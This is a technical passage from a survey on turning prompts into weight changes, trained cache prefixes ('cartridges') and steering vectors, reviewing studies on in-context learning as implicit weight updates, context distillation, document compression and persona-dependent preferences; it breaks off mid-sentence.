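In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network. With attention, each added example changed the patch less than the one before, while the recurrent network's patches never settled. They suggest this is one reason recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But the size of each change is $\|W(\delta_{n+1} - \delta_n)\| / \|a\|$, where $\delta_n$ is the shift after $n$ examples. The result therefore shows only that attention's output settles as examples accumulate and the recurrent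 network's does not, which one could see without computing any patch.

### Extensions to realistic blocks

The original work left some gaps between the theorem and the models people use. In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour, in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every position in the sequence, to blocks after the first, and to the usual arrangement in which normalisation comes before both attention and the MLP. They also corrected the treatment of skip connections, which had left the token's own vector out of the MLP's input. If $f$ is the full input to the MLP without the context, and $g_i$ is the input at position $i$ with it, the patch is

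$$\Delta W_i = \frac{W(g_i - f)\,f^\top}{\|f\|^2} .$$

Tests on five-layer transformers, again with linear regression, matched the formula closely.

In this version, the run without context contains only the last token, even when the patch has to reproduce the output at an earlier position. The patch then has to compensate for a different token as well as the missing context. This is possible because the formula works for any vector $g_i$ and any non-zero $f$, whether or not a prompt caused the difference between them.

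Innocenti and Achour also compared the patches for different tokens. Within a given sequence, the pattern of similarities between positions was much the same in every block. The last token's patches in different blocks showed no consistent relationship.

Many current models have no bias vectors, so they have no $b'$ to absorb the skip connection's missing $\delta$. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for Gemma, Google's family of open models, in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, first released in November 2025. A Gemma MLP multiplies its input by two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and combines the results. It then normalises its output and multiplies each entry by the corresponding entry of a trained scale vector $m$.

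Let $v$ and $v_C$ be the vectors that enter this part of the block without and with the prompt, $z$ and $z_C$ their normalised versions, and $h$ the MLP's normalised output with the prompt, before scaling. The patches are

$$\Delta W_{\text{gate}} = \frac{W_{\text{gate}}(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{up}} = \frac{W_{\text{up}}(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2}, \qquad \Delta m = \frac{v_C - v}{h},$$

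where the last division is entry by entry. The matrix patches give the MLP the same internal result as before, and the new scale makes up for what the skip connection lacks. If an entry of $h$ is close to zero, the matching entry of $\Delta m$ becomes very large, which causes trouble at low numerical precision. A more stable version puts most of the correction into the MLP's output matrix and leaves only a small remainder for $m$.

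Other designs need different corrections, but Goldwaser and colleagues give a general condition for such a correction to exist. Some change to the MLP's early parameters must be able to cancel a change in its input, and some change to its late parameters must be able to produce any desired change in its output. They show that Llama, Mistral, Qwen, GPT-2 and several other model families satisfy this condition as long as certain activations are not zero. It would fail for a block whose final normalisation had a fixed scale, because normalisation limits the output's length while the shift from attention is unlimited, but they know of no real model built that way.

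### Matching real language models token by token

Goldwaser and colleagues tested the patches on Gemma 3 1B with five written prompts. One asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They ran the original model with the prompt and recorded the output of every block. They then patched the model block by block until it gave the same outputs without the prompt, and compared the two models' next-token logits. For every new token, they computed new patches that absorbed both the prompt and all the tokens generated so far.

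With 32-bit numbers, the logits were almost identical and both models always chose the same token. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and the more stable patches raised this to 100%. Falcon-7B, another open model, reached 100% in bfloat16 without the more stable patches. The method also worked on the larger Gemma 3 4B with an image in the prompt.

These percentages measure agreement on one token at a time. Whenever the two models disagreed, the experiment recorded the mismatch and continued both from the original model's choice, so an early error couldn't affect the rest of the sentence. The results don't mean that the patched model could write the forecast by itself. Goldwaser and colleagues warn that reusing one token's patches while the model writes freely would fail, because the newly generated tokens also affect attention.

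Where to put the patches is also partly arbitrary. Patching only the last block could in principle reproduce the whole prompt's effect, but in practice it caused numerical problems. Patching only the last few blocks worked nearly as well as patching all of them. We therefore can't tell from an exact match which layers of the original model use the prompt.

### Does the model learn by changing its weights?

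Dherin and colleagues present the theorem as a possible explanation of in-context learning, but computing a token-patch requires $\delta$, and getting $\delta$ requires running attention with the prompt. By then, attention has already done what an explanation would have to account for, such as finding the relevant examples and extracting the pattern, and the patch only re-expresses the result. Dherin and colleagues accept that the model never computes $\delta$ as such in a single run. They describe it as an analytical device, similar to the interventions researchers use to measure how much one component of a model contributes to its output.

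The theorem is also too general to explain why some models learn from examples and others don't. Dherin and colleagues note that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. An untrained model has token-patches too, even though it can't learn a task from its prompt. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run side by side, so the MLP in each block never receives that block's attention output, but Goldwaser and colleagues can still write the prompt's effect as a change to that MLP's weights.

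The link to gradient descent needs similar care. If we add the prompt's tokens one at a time and compute the patch after each, we get a sequence of weight matrices $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_n$. Dherin and colleagues show that each step in this sequence is a gradient descent step on a certain loss. But any sequence of matrices has this property. If $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, then the step follows the gradient of

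$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\operatorname{trace}(G_i^\top W)$$

with step size $h$. Even the numbers 3, 5, 4 follow gradient descent with a step size of one, if the loss is $-2w$ for the first move and $w$ for the second. Normal training lowers a loss chosen beforehand, whereas here the loss is built from the step it is meant to explain.

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the particular gradient is interesting because it measures how much each additional token changes the attention output. They also show that, with linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the sequence amounts to one step of ordinary gradient descent on a least-squares loss. That is a real learning rule, but this result relies on the assumption that the theorem avoided, and it shows only that suitable weights exist.

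Dherin and colleagues' appendix gives a different sequence for the same prompt, which absorbs the tokens from the front and removes each from the context as it goes. The final matrix is then $W_0$ multiplied by one factor per prompt token, each the identity matrix plus a rank-one correction. They hope that studying these factors, for example whether their order matters, could give prompt writing a firmer basis. This sequence and the earlier one both reproduce the model's output, but they generally pass through different matrices and need not end at the same one, so a prompt has no unique "learning path" through weight space.

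Direct tests on language models also give little support to the gradient-descent reading. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the evidence of Dai and colleagues, who had found that prompting and fine-tuning shift attention outputs in similar directions. The average similarity was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The paper showed that two unrelated random shifts can score 0.25 if they are large enough, because the measure rescales the outputs before comparing them.

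They then removed the rescaling and added a baseline of untrained models. Across five datasets, the average similarity was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention weights, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained model 0.15. Untrained models do no in-context learning, so most of the similarity must have another source. The fine-tuning comparison by Dherin and colleagues would be more convincing with the same baseline.

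Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that a prompt's effect on a layer depends only on the layers below it, while fine-tuning changes a layer using gradients from the layers above. When they changed fine-tuning so that each layer learned only from its own prediction, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights, which is still low. Token-patches don't have this mismatch, since each one depends only on its own block and those below.

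Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer could perform gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that ordinary language models do. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues supports the first claim. At the size of LLaMA-7B, it would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

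A prompted model's answer depends on the order of its examples, unlike a gradient step on a whole batch. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten orders. Its predictions varied more when the examples were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, even with training methods that process examples one by one. This is evidence against gradient descent as an explanation of in-context learning, but not against the theorem, because the token-patch changes whenever the model's output does.

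Dherin and colleagues have since explained that they call the weight change "implicit" because the patched run is a different computation with the same output, and is "never performed on the hardware". Goldwaser and colleagues likewise state that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm. On that reading, the theorem is sound, but it is a translation between two descriptions of a model's behaviour, and phrases such as "the model rewrites its own weights" overstate the result.

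### Token-patches for trained prefixes

The theorem also applies to trained prefixes, because it doesn't require the context to be text. Like a text prompt, a trained prefix changes the attention output from $a$ to $a + \delta$, so it has token-patches too.

For a prefix with a single position, the formula for one attention head gives $\delta$ directly from the prefix's share of attention $\alpha_i$, its value $v_p$ and the old output $t_i$:

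$$\delta_i = \alpha_i\,(v_p - t_i) .$$

In the two-dimensional example without a skip connection, a prefix that gets 40% of the attention and has the value $v_p = (1, 2.5)$ produces the desired shift of $(0, 1)$ for the token at $(1, 0)$. For the token at $(0, 1)$, the same prefix and share of attention produce a shift of $(0.4, 0.6)$, and therefore a different patch. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the formula holds only within one layer.

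Replacing a prefix completely requires a separate patch to $W$ for every input token in every block, because later tokens attend to earlier ones. For a 500-token input and a model with 24 blocks, that is 12,000 patches. A LoRA update is a single change per matrix, shared by all tokens and inputs. A prefix is more flexible in this respect because its equivalent weight change adapts to each token.

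The theorem turns any prefix into weight changes but doesn't show how to turn a given weight change into a prefix, so a prefix can't necessarily do whatever a rank-one LoRA can. The patches all come from the same few keys and values, so training can't choose them independently. To imitate a LoRA update to $W$, a single prefix would have to produce the right shift at every token of every input, and usually no prefix can. The theorem is therefore consistent with Petrov and colleagues' counting experiment, in which a rank-one LoRA succeeded and a prefix failed.

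## Turning a long prompt into a weight patch or a short trained prefix

A token-patch works for only one token, so replacing a prompt requires a fixed substitute that also works on new inputs, such as a single change to the weights or a short trained prefix. Either substitute is generally an approximation, and its quality depends on how closely the model's replies match those it gives with the full prompt.

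### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to match, without a prompt, the outputs it gives with that prompt. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the idea in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They had made a pretrained language model behave like an assistant by placing 14 sample conversations before each request, and they wanted the same behaviour without the long prompt.

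The model with the context $c$, and with its original weights $\phi$, acts as the teacher. The student starts as a copy of it, with weights $\theta$, and doesn't see $c$. For text $x$ that might follow the context, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} .$$

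The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. This loss uses the probability of every possible token at each position, whereas fine-tuning on the teacher's replies would use only the token the teacher wrote.

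Distillation also differs from fine-tuning on the context itself. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would teach the model to write those conversations, while distillation teaches it to reply as it does with them in its prompt. The method lost little in this case, with the prompted model's replies beating the distilled model's in about 53% of direct comparisons.

The same loss can train all the weights, a LoRA or a prefix, because it specifies what the student should imitate but not which parameters to update.

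### One weight patch for many tokens

Mazzawi and colleagues fit their single weight change, called a thought patch, to a prompt's token-patches over many examples, without gradient descent. Context distillation compares output probabilities, whereas thought patching compares attention outputs inside the model. For each batch of examples, *Transmuting prompts into weights* goes through these steps:

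1. Run the original model on the prompt, the input and the model's answer, and record the attention outputs in every layer.
2. Run the patched model, which at first is the same as the original, on the input and answer without the prompt.
3. In each layer, subtract the second set of attention outputs from the first. This gives a shift $\delta_i$ for each token $i$, whose attention output without the prompt is $a_i$.
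4. Fit one vector and one matrix to these shifts, multiply both by a step size, and add them to the layer's bias and MLP weights.

The vector is the mean of the shifts. The matrix comes from least squares, which looks for the $M$ that best turns each $a_i$ into the required change $W\delta_i$:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i, \qquad \Delta = \arg\min_M \sum_{i=1}^n \|M a_i - W\delta_i\|^2 = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n W\delta_i a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

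Take the three tokens from the earlier two-dimensional example, with attention outputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and suppose the prompt shifts each by $(0,1)$. With $W$ equal to the identity, least squares gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix shifts the first two tokens by $(0, 0.67)$ and the third by $(0, 1.33)$. It is wrong for all three, but no other matrix has a smaller total squared error.

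Mazzawi and colleagues use the mean to justify computing steering vectors by averaging. Averaging is a sensible choice because the mean is always the best constant approximation in squared error, but this doesn't show that one constant vector is close enough to work.

The inverse in the formula exists only if the $a_i$ span the whole space. Mazzawi and colleagues tested Gemma 3 1B, whose vectors have 1,152 entries. Ten short examples contain only a few hundred tokens, so many different matrices fit them equally well. A penalty on large entries can be used to select one, but the researchers set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments.

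### Where the patch falls short of the prompt

They used five or ten examples for most tasks. Because Gemma has no bias vectors, they put the vector into the MLP's output matrix. The table compares the original model with the prompt to the patched model without it.

| Task and measure | With the prompt | With the patch only |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
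| Rewriting toxic comments, remaining toxicity | 6.7% | 6.22% |
| Rewriting toxic comments, similarity to a human rewrite | 68.09 | 62.16 |
| French words to English, similarity | 97.37% | 92.74% |
| Spanish words to English, similarity | 98.4% | 94.99% |
| Capitals and countries, accuracy | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up values in an invented 32-entry dictionary, accuracy | 100% | 91% |

The original comments had a toxicity of 90.53%, so the patch removed nearly all of it. Its small advantage over the prompt is within the margin of error. But the patched model's rewrites were further in meaning from the human versions, and a rewrite can become less toxic by leaving things out.

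The translation scores use a BERT model to measure how similar the model's word is to the correct one, so a wrong but related word can still score well. Answers on the capitals and countries task had to match exactly, and the patch lost 31 points on it. The paper's description of the patched model as "highly comparable" to full prompting on these tasks fits translation but not capitals. The perfect arithmetic scores are the patch's best over ten steps, measured on 20 test problems.

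The dictionary experiment also shows how much the patch depends on wording. The questions used for fitting took forms such as "the value of [key] is". When the test instead asked what was stored under the key, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% with 32 entries, and from 100% to 83.3% with four. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The patch was fitted to match the vectors that certain phrasings produce, and the fit did not constrain its effect on other phrasings.

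### A short cache in place of a long document

Replacing a prompt is more worthwhile when the prompt is a long document than when it is a one-line instruction, because a long document's key-value cache takes so much memory. Answering one question about 128,000 tokens of text with LLaMA 70B requires 84 gigabytes of cache, according to *Cartridges*. The study uses prefix-tuning with the context-distillation loss to train a short prefix for each document, called a cartridge, whose cache takes far less memory.

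Eyuboglu and colleagues first tried training the cache to predict the document's own text. The model learned to recite a financial filing almost perfectly, using 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it handled other questions about the filing badly. They then developed a procedure called self-study:

1. Cut the document into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. Show the model a chunk along with one of five general kinds of request, such as asking a question, summarizing or writing something creative. The model writes a user's message about the chunk.
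3. Have the same model, with the chunk in view, answer the message.
4. Train the cache $Z$ so that the frozen model, with only $Z$ in front, gives the same next-token probabilities as the model with the chunk $\tilde{c}$ in front:

$$\min_Z \sum_{(x, \tilde{c})} \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}, x_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\phi(\cdot \mid Z, x_{<i})\big).$$

The teacher processes one chunk at a time, so the document can be longer than the model's context window. Llama 8B has a context window of 128,000 tokens, but Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge for it from a 484,000-token grammar of Kalamang, a language with few speakers. With this cartridge, the model translated Kalamang about as well as it did with a 60,000-token version of the book that experts had shortened by hand.

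Averaged over the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of having the document in context while using 38.6 times less memory, and a server could produce up to 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory savings were about tenfold for a set of long medical records (LongHealth) and up to a hundredfold for research papers (QASPER). Methods that shorten the text or discard cache entries were already losing quality at twofold compression. Training with the KL loss gave 51.3% accuracy on the medical questions, against 47.6% for ordinary next-token training on the same synthetic conversations.

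*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) applied the published recipe to single patient records with Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was 41.5% with no record, 48.7% with an untrained cache of the record's opening tokens, and 59.2% after training. Training corrected 195 of the untrained cache's 1,000 answers but made 90 correct ones wrong. No cache size met both the study's accuracy target and its tenfold compression target, so the reported savings may not carry over to every model and document.

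### The same document as a LoRA

Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran self-study with a LoRA in place of the cache, giving both the same amount of memory. The cache did better on questions about the document. On LongHealth, the best cache scored 55.6% and used 0.96 gigabytes. The best LoRA scored 47.25% and used 0.26 gigabytes, and larger LoRAs did worse.

The gap was wider on MMLU, a test of general knowledge unrelated to the documents. Accuracy with a cache was 54.7% at the smallest size and 54.3% at the largest, but it fell to 45.3% with the largest LoRA. The paper gives the smallest LoRA's score as 54.7% in one place and 60.0% in another. If the higher figure is right, a small cache harms general knowledge more than a small LoRA does.

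This seems to contradict the experiments in which prefix-tuning fell behind LoRA on recent models. Those experiments taught the model a task from very few examples, whereas self-study supplies tens of thousands of conversations and the cache starts as the keys and values of real text. Matching the two methods' memory use also led to LoRAs with ranks as high as 1,632, far above what people normally use. The results therefore favour a cache for storing a long document, but they are little evidence of which method is better for teaching a style or a task.

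### What training changes in the keys and values

*Learned Structure in Cartridges* measured how much a cartridge's key and value vectors rotated between training checkpoints, and found that values often rotated ten times as much as keys. This fits the paper's account of keys as routers and suggests that the values hold most of the document's content.

To test this, the study combined the values of a cartridge trained on medical records with the keys of one trained on a different text. With keys from a financial filing, Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers fell from 76 to 68 out of 200, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 60 to 57. With keys from a research paper, Qwen3-4B's fell more, from 71 to 57.

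The losses may be small because both cartridges started from the same Wikipedia article. If keys barely move in training, the two sets of keys must still be similar. But many individual answers changed, which total accuracy doesn't show. Of the 68 questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after the swap, it had answered only 34 correctly before, where about 26 would be expected by chance. For Qwen3-4B, the overlap was 40, against 20 expected by chance. The keys are therefore partly interchangeable, at least between cartridges with the same starting text.

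### Joining separately trained cartridges

If cartridges can be combined freely, a library needs only one per document. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this with annual reports from four companies. They placed two cartridges one after the other, with no further training, and asked questions that needed both reports. The pair predicted the correct answers better than either cartridge alone. It also beat putting the text of both reports in the prompt, but that text had to be cut to fit the context window.

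The method breaks down when many cartridges are loaded at once. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained a cartridge for each of 20 patient records and tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with five options. The model scored 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, below the 37.5% it scored with no record.

Training the cartridges together fixed most of this. In a quarter of the training examples, Hardalov and colleagues loaded a random number of other patients' cartridges alongside the right one, so that it was trained to work with others present. Accuracy with all 20 loaded rose to 77.8%, close to the 79.0% for the right one alone. A version trained with only ten cartridges active reached 56.4%.

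Shepard's results fall between these two. Joining two cartridges lowered the score by 3.75 points, which could be chance, while joining four lowered it by 16.9 and joining eight by 26.25. Each cartridge begins with its own copy of the start-of-text token, which normally occurs once and attracts a lot of attention. Removing the extra copies cut the loss with eight cartridges to 12.5 points.

Shepard also tried using other patients' material for 30% of each cartridge's training conversations, but this didn't help. Unlike Hardalov and colleagues, Shepard did not load the other cartridges during training on these conversations. That may explain the different outcomes, although the models and compression levels also differed.

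A single large cartridge for the whole collection is a poor substitute for separate ones. On questions about tables in financial reports, Hardalov and colleagues scored at best 14.1% with one shared cartridge, and 45.0% with separate cartridges at twentyfold compression when they loaded the right one. Dense figures were hard to compress in any form. The score fell from 66.8% with the original text to 62.7% at twofold compression and 23.0% at a hundredfold. For technical support documents, the score did not fall even at a hundredfold.

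A search system can choose which cartridges to load. On the patient records, this scored about 75%, matching the best result from retrieving text passages, with 2,673 tokens in the prompt instead of 9,860. Retrieved text did slightly better on the technical support questions, where the answer often had to reproduce exact wording.

### Questions that have nothing to do with the document

A user who has loaded a medical record may still ask about something unrelated, such as Saturn. The model can mostly ignore an irrelevant document in its context, because its attention to the document can drop when the query doesn't match. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) found that cartridges interfere more than the full documents they replace. With an unrelated cartridge loaded, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families did worse on general knowledge and on following instructions,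 and they sometimes invented a quotation from the cartridge's document to justify an answer.

The training objective helps explain this interference. Every self-study conversation is about the document, so the loss doesn't penalize a cartridge for disturbing other answers. Longer training didn't solve the problem. Methods that keep selected entries from the original cache interfered much less, but they preserved less of the document.

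Laguna and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds ordinary requests to the training data and uses the replies the model gives without the document as targets. Making these examples 1% of the training tokens reduced the damage substantially, and making them 5% did so with little or no loss on questions about the document. The other remedy leaves the cartridge unchanged and compares each incoming question with the self-study questions. If the new question is too different, the system answers without the cartridge. This check accepted more than 90% of relevant questions and rejected more than 90% of unrelated ones. It adds some computation because the model has to process each accepted question again with the cartridge loaded.

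### Cost, removal and correction

A thought patch takes the least compute to make, since it needs two passes for each of a few examples. A good cartridge for Llama 8B took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors, which is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about the same document. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes separate optimization for each context as too slow for interactive use, and instead trains one mapping in advance that does this work for new contexts. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) likewise turns a new document into a LoRA without a training run for that document.

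The storage needed depends on the length of the prompt. In Gemma 3 1B, the cache for a 60-token instruction takes about 1.6 megabytes. A full thought patch changes three matrices in each of 26 layers and takes about 1.2 gigabytes if stored separately. Keeping only 40 components of each matrix, as Mazzawi and colleagues did for the larger dictionaries, would reduce this to about 50 megabytes, still some thirty times the size of the cache it replaces.

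For long documents, however, a cartridge can be about as large as a LoRA. By Hardalov and colleagues' figures, a patient record of 11,700 tokens takes about 1.7 gigabytes as an ordinary cache in Qwen3-8B and about 86 megabytes as a cartridge at twentyfold compression. A rank-16 LoRA on all of the model's attention and MLP matrices is about the same size as that cartridge, and its size doesn't depend on the document's length.

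A patch or a LoRA merged into the weights adds no computation to each reply, but it applies to every request that uses those weights. A cartridge does add computation, because each new token has to attend to the positions it takes up, but existing servers can load a different one for each user. Serving many separate LoRAs requires special software.

All three are reversible. Unloading a cartridge or an unmerged LoRA restores the original model exactly, while undoing a merged change is safest with a saved copy of the weights. None of them is easy to edit, because a trained cache or matrix has no entry that someone can delete to remove a single sentence of the prompt. Hardalov and colleagues warn that this makes private information in a cartridge hard to find and remove.

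Adding documents has a similar drawback. Shepard added 13 patient records to one cartridge, one at a time. When each update trained only on the new record, final accuracy was 37.5%, barely above the 35.0% of a cartridge that was never updated. Mixing in half of the earlier training data raised accuracy to 51.8%, with about half the compute of training from scratch.

The alternative is to leave the stored version alone and put a correction next to it. Shepard tested this mainly with ordinary saved caches, using questions that required combining two facts. The model used a single realistic correction only about a third of the time, whether it came as text or cache entries. When the correction repeated the user's question and labelled its answer as verified, the model used it 92% of the time. But it also accepted a false answer in the same format 88% of the time.

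## How strongly and predictably prefixes steer behaviour

Multiplying a steering vector by a larger number strengthens its effect. Users can adjust a written prompt only by changing its wording, and it is hard to predict how much a more forceful sentence will change the reply. However, a prompt needs no training examples and no access to the model's activations.

### Written prompts and steering vectors on the same task

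In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) compared the two methods on summarisation. They tested thirteen open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, on chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. For each property they wanted to control, they prepared 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that property. The steering vector was the average difference between the paired texts' activations at the last token in a chosen layer.

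The vector method added this vector, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to that layer's activations while the model wrote its summary. The prompt method added an instruction to the request, such as to use simple language or emphasise optimistic viewpoints. The table shows average scores on news articles for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights.

| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Vector, λ = 1 | Vector, λ = 2 |
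|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a chosen topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, the vector had about as much effect as the prompt. At strength 2, it had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment but no longer simplified the text as well. Prompts were better at making the text more complex, reaching 7.19 compared with at most 6.69 for the vectors.

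Prompts had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. Vectors steered more strongly, but at strengths above 2 they badly damaged quality in every model. The models first added false details that suited the target, such as happy events that the article never mentioned, and then began repeating words associated with it. Toxicity was the hardest property to induce, probably because of the models' safety training. Vectors strong enough to produce toxic text often reduced the summary to repeated toxic words.

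Steering vectors also have their advantage in strength mainly in small models. Both methods worked better as models grew, but prompts improved more and matched vectors in the larger models. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering Gemma 2 models towards chosen concepts, prompting outperformed fine-tuning and every steering-vector method tested. Braun and colleagues tried up to eleven strengths for each vector but only encouraging, neutral and discouraging prompts, so a more forceful prompt might have narrowed the gap even in small models.

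Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave the strongest control. With Gemma 3 12B, an encouraging or discouraging prompt and a vector at strength 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction. Without the prompt, the vector needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. At higher strengths, the combination had less of an advantage and harmed the text more than the vector alone. Braun and colleagues therefore recommend using a prompt with a vector of moderate strength.

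### Traits that a vector handles badly

Sentiment and reading level affect a whole text, but many preferences show only in parts of it. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed the vectors from replies each model wrote when prompted to show or avoid a trait, after an AI judge discarded replies that did not comply. They then tuned each vector's layer and strength to bring out the trait as much as possible while keeping the text coherent.

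Vectors for bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capital letters, and formal and informal tone worked well in both models. Those for rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style and third-person narration were among the least effective in both. Rhyme matters most at the end of a line, but the vector is applied equally to every token. The models could produce all these traits when prompted, since each vector came from prompted replies that had scored above 50 out of 100 for its trait. The less effective vectors therefore lost something that the prompts had conveyed.

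The vectors' effects also depended on the task. The vectors came from answers to short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?", and many had less effect when the models summarised documents or wrote emails. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly to these tasks, while tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because the two settings used different judges and scales. When Subbiah and colleagues applied up to four vectors at once, each trait became weaker as they added more vectors, with all four methods of combining them.

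### Text that reproduces a steering vector

The token-patch theorem turns any prompt into a change of weights or activations, but it offers no route back. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, looks for one by searching for text with the same effect as a given steering vector. The test case is a vector that makes a model answer in German, and the search works as follows:

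1. Run the model on German question-and-answer pairs and on their English counterparts, and take the average difference in activations at four layers.
2. Add these vectors at a few fixed positions between the user's message and the reply, and record the resulting activations $\hat h_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$.
3. Remove the vectors, append a string of tokens $s$ to the user's message, and measure how far the activations at the same positions are from the recorded ones:

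$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\big\|h_i^{(\ell)}(s) - \hat h_i^{(\ell)}\big\|^2 .$$

4. Use the gradient to list promising replacements for each token in the string, try a batch of single replacements, keep the best string, and repeat.

The string comes after the user's message but before the reply, so it still acts as a prefix to the reply. The thesis reports that the string reproduced the vector's behaviour almost perfectly, and that strings trained on many requests at once also worked well on new requests and in other models. The experiments used four models with 1.7 billion to 4 billion weights.

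German is an easy case: some suitable text was bound to exist, because the plain instruction "Answer in German" has the same effect. Akar concludes that how much the text loses compared with the vector depends on the concept. The result shows that some steering vectors have an equivalent among ordinary tokens, but not that all of them do.

### Preferences under a prompted persona

A prompt that assigns a persona can change many behaviours at once, including some its writer didn't consider. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal inside the model that would predict these changes. They had Gemma 3 27B repeatedly choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving an equation or writing a story, and used its choices to estimate how strongly it favoured each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe, which is a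 weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict these preference scores. On new tasks, the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual scores was 0.87.

The researchers trained the probe without persona prompts, yet its scores changed appropriately when they added one. After a sentence such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese closely followed changes in the model's choices ($r \approx 0.95$). In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to make the persona like or dislike something. In 36 of 40 cases, the matching task's score rose the most of 50 tasks between the two versions.

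Whole personas were harder to predict. Gilg and colleagues wrote paragraph-long prompts for six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man. A probe trained on the default assistant predicted each character's preferences better than the assistant's own preferences did. The cruel man's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's ($r = -0.15$), but the probe still predicted them weakly ($r = 0.24$). When a probe trained on one prompted persona predicted another's preferences, $r$ was typically 0.4 to 0.7 and averaged about 0.44. At that average, the probe explains roughly a fifth of the variation.

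The probe's weights also worked as a steering vector. Adding this vector at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's raised the chance that the model chose the first task. Across the six personas, this chance ranged from about 5% with the strongest steering against a task to about 95% with the strongest steering towards it. In open-ended conversation, the same vector made the cruel character crueller but had no measurable effect on the default assistant's cruelty. A steering vector's effect can therefore depend on the prompt used with it.

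The signal almost disappeared when Gilg and colleagues trained the persona into the weights by fine-tuning Qwen 3.5 122B to be a sadist. The assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences at $r = -0.10$, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted the assistant's at $r = 0.05$. However, the contrast is not purely between prompts and weights, because they also measured the sadist under a persona prompt and ran the main experiments with prompted personas on Gemma, a much smaller model. They found the opposite result with eleven characters that other researchers had trained into Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, where the assistant's probe beat the simple comparison of preferences for every character. The near-zero result may therefore reflect the larger model or the kind of fine-tuning as much as the difference between prompting and changing the weights.

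### What survives a change of wording

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured persona prompts one attribute at a time. Each prompt describes a person, sets out a situation and asks for answer A or B. The effect of an attribute is the change in the log odds of A when only that attribute changes:

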